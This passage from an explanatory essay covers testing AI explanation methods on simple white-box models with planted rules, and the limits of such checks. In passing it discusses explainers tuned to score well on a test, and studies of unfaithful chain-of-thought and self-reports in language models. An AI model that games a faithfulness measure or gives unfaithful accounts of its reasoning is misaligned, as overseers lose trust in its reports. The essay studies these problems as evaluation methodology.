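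Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing error rates between them. This is impossible with an opaque model because nobody knows which explanations are true. A tester can at least compare the judge's error rates across decision trees, linear models and language models with planted rules, such as those in *Pando*. Large differences would be a reason not to apply any one set of rates to an opaque model. Similar rates would be more reassuring, but the judge could still behave differently on a new kind of model.

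The explainer may also behave differently on a simple model than on a complex one. Some explainers make assumptions that happen to hold for simple models, as LIME's linear approximation does for a linear model. A small model can also be searched almost exhaustively. If income and debt each have 20 possible values, an explainer could try all 400 combinations and work out the toy lender's rule, but 20 such features would have about 10²⁶ combinations.

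A simple model can also be an unfairly difficult test for an explainer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues studied decision trees whose correct explanations were a few pixels scattered across each image. Heat maps for image networks usually highlight compact areas, because those networks detect local patterns. An explainer designed to find compact areas could fail on the trees and still describe a network well.

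Developers may also tune explainers to the check. An explainer that always names one or two features and a threshold would do well on small trees, but it would give the same kind of explanation for a network without thresholds. The nearest evidence is *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), in which Sun, Wang and colleagues trained three language models to score better on measures of whether written reasoning was faithful. Training for one measure based on the text of the reasoning did not always improve the others. Training for measures based on the knowledge stored in the model's parameters led to more consistent gains. A higher score on one test can therefore reflect progress specific to that test.

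Generating new random rules prevents an explainer from memorising answers, but the explainer can still learn what the tester's models have in common. A stricter test would keep one type of model secret. For instance, developers could tune their explainer on trees and linear models, and the tester could then test it on nearest-neighbour classifiers or planted rules with a different structure.

The check on the toy lender also leaves out features that people cannot name, because every reason the toy lender uses has a word. A neural network may rely on a combination of thousands of numbers that matches no human concept. An explainer that has to write a sentence may then choose the nearest familiar word, and the check would not have tested whether that word is accurate.

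A tester could reproduce a mild version of this problem by giving a white-box model inputs with meaningless labels and a rule that combines them, such as 3*a* − 2*b* + *c*. The tester, knowing the rule, could give credit to an explainer that stated the formula or admitted that the rule had no simple description. This would test whether the explainer invents a familiar reason, but not whether sentences can describe the much more complicated features of a large network.

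### Why the check works best as a minimum standard

These differences make a pass weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all explainers are faithful on large networks, and that 90% of the faithful ones and 60% of the unfaithful ones would pass an easy white-box check. A pass would then raise the probability that an explainer is faithful on large networks from 50% to 60%, and a failure would lower it to 20%. The same imbalance arises whenever the check is easy enough for most explainers to pass.

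*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) proposes a test with the same limited role for language models' reports about themselves. The tester adds a message that sounds relevant but has no effect on the task, such as "calibration complete", and checks whether the model's reported confidence or confusion changes. The report is unfaithful if it changes when the model's functional state has not, but a report that stays the same could still be wrong for other reasons, so the paper calls the test necessary but not sufficient.

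A failure counts against an explainer only if the explainer is meant for that kind of model and the correct explanation passes the same test.

This standard is useful even though nobody needs an explanation of a two-threshold lender, because tests on simple models have already exposed real faults. *XAI-Units*, for example, detected a normalisation error in a popular package. It is also much better to reject a faulty explainer at this stage than to discover the problem in a bank or a hospital.

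Testers can learn more from a pass by trying the explainer on gradually harder models. They could begin with rules that have two conditions, then add more conditions, interactions and irrelevant features, and finish with rules planted in neural networks. If an explainer is right 98% of the time with two conditions but 70% of the time with six, testers have little reason to trust it on a model with thousands of interacting features. Accuracy that stays at 98% throughout strengthens the case for using the explainer on an opaque model, although that model may still differ from every model in the series.
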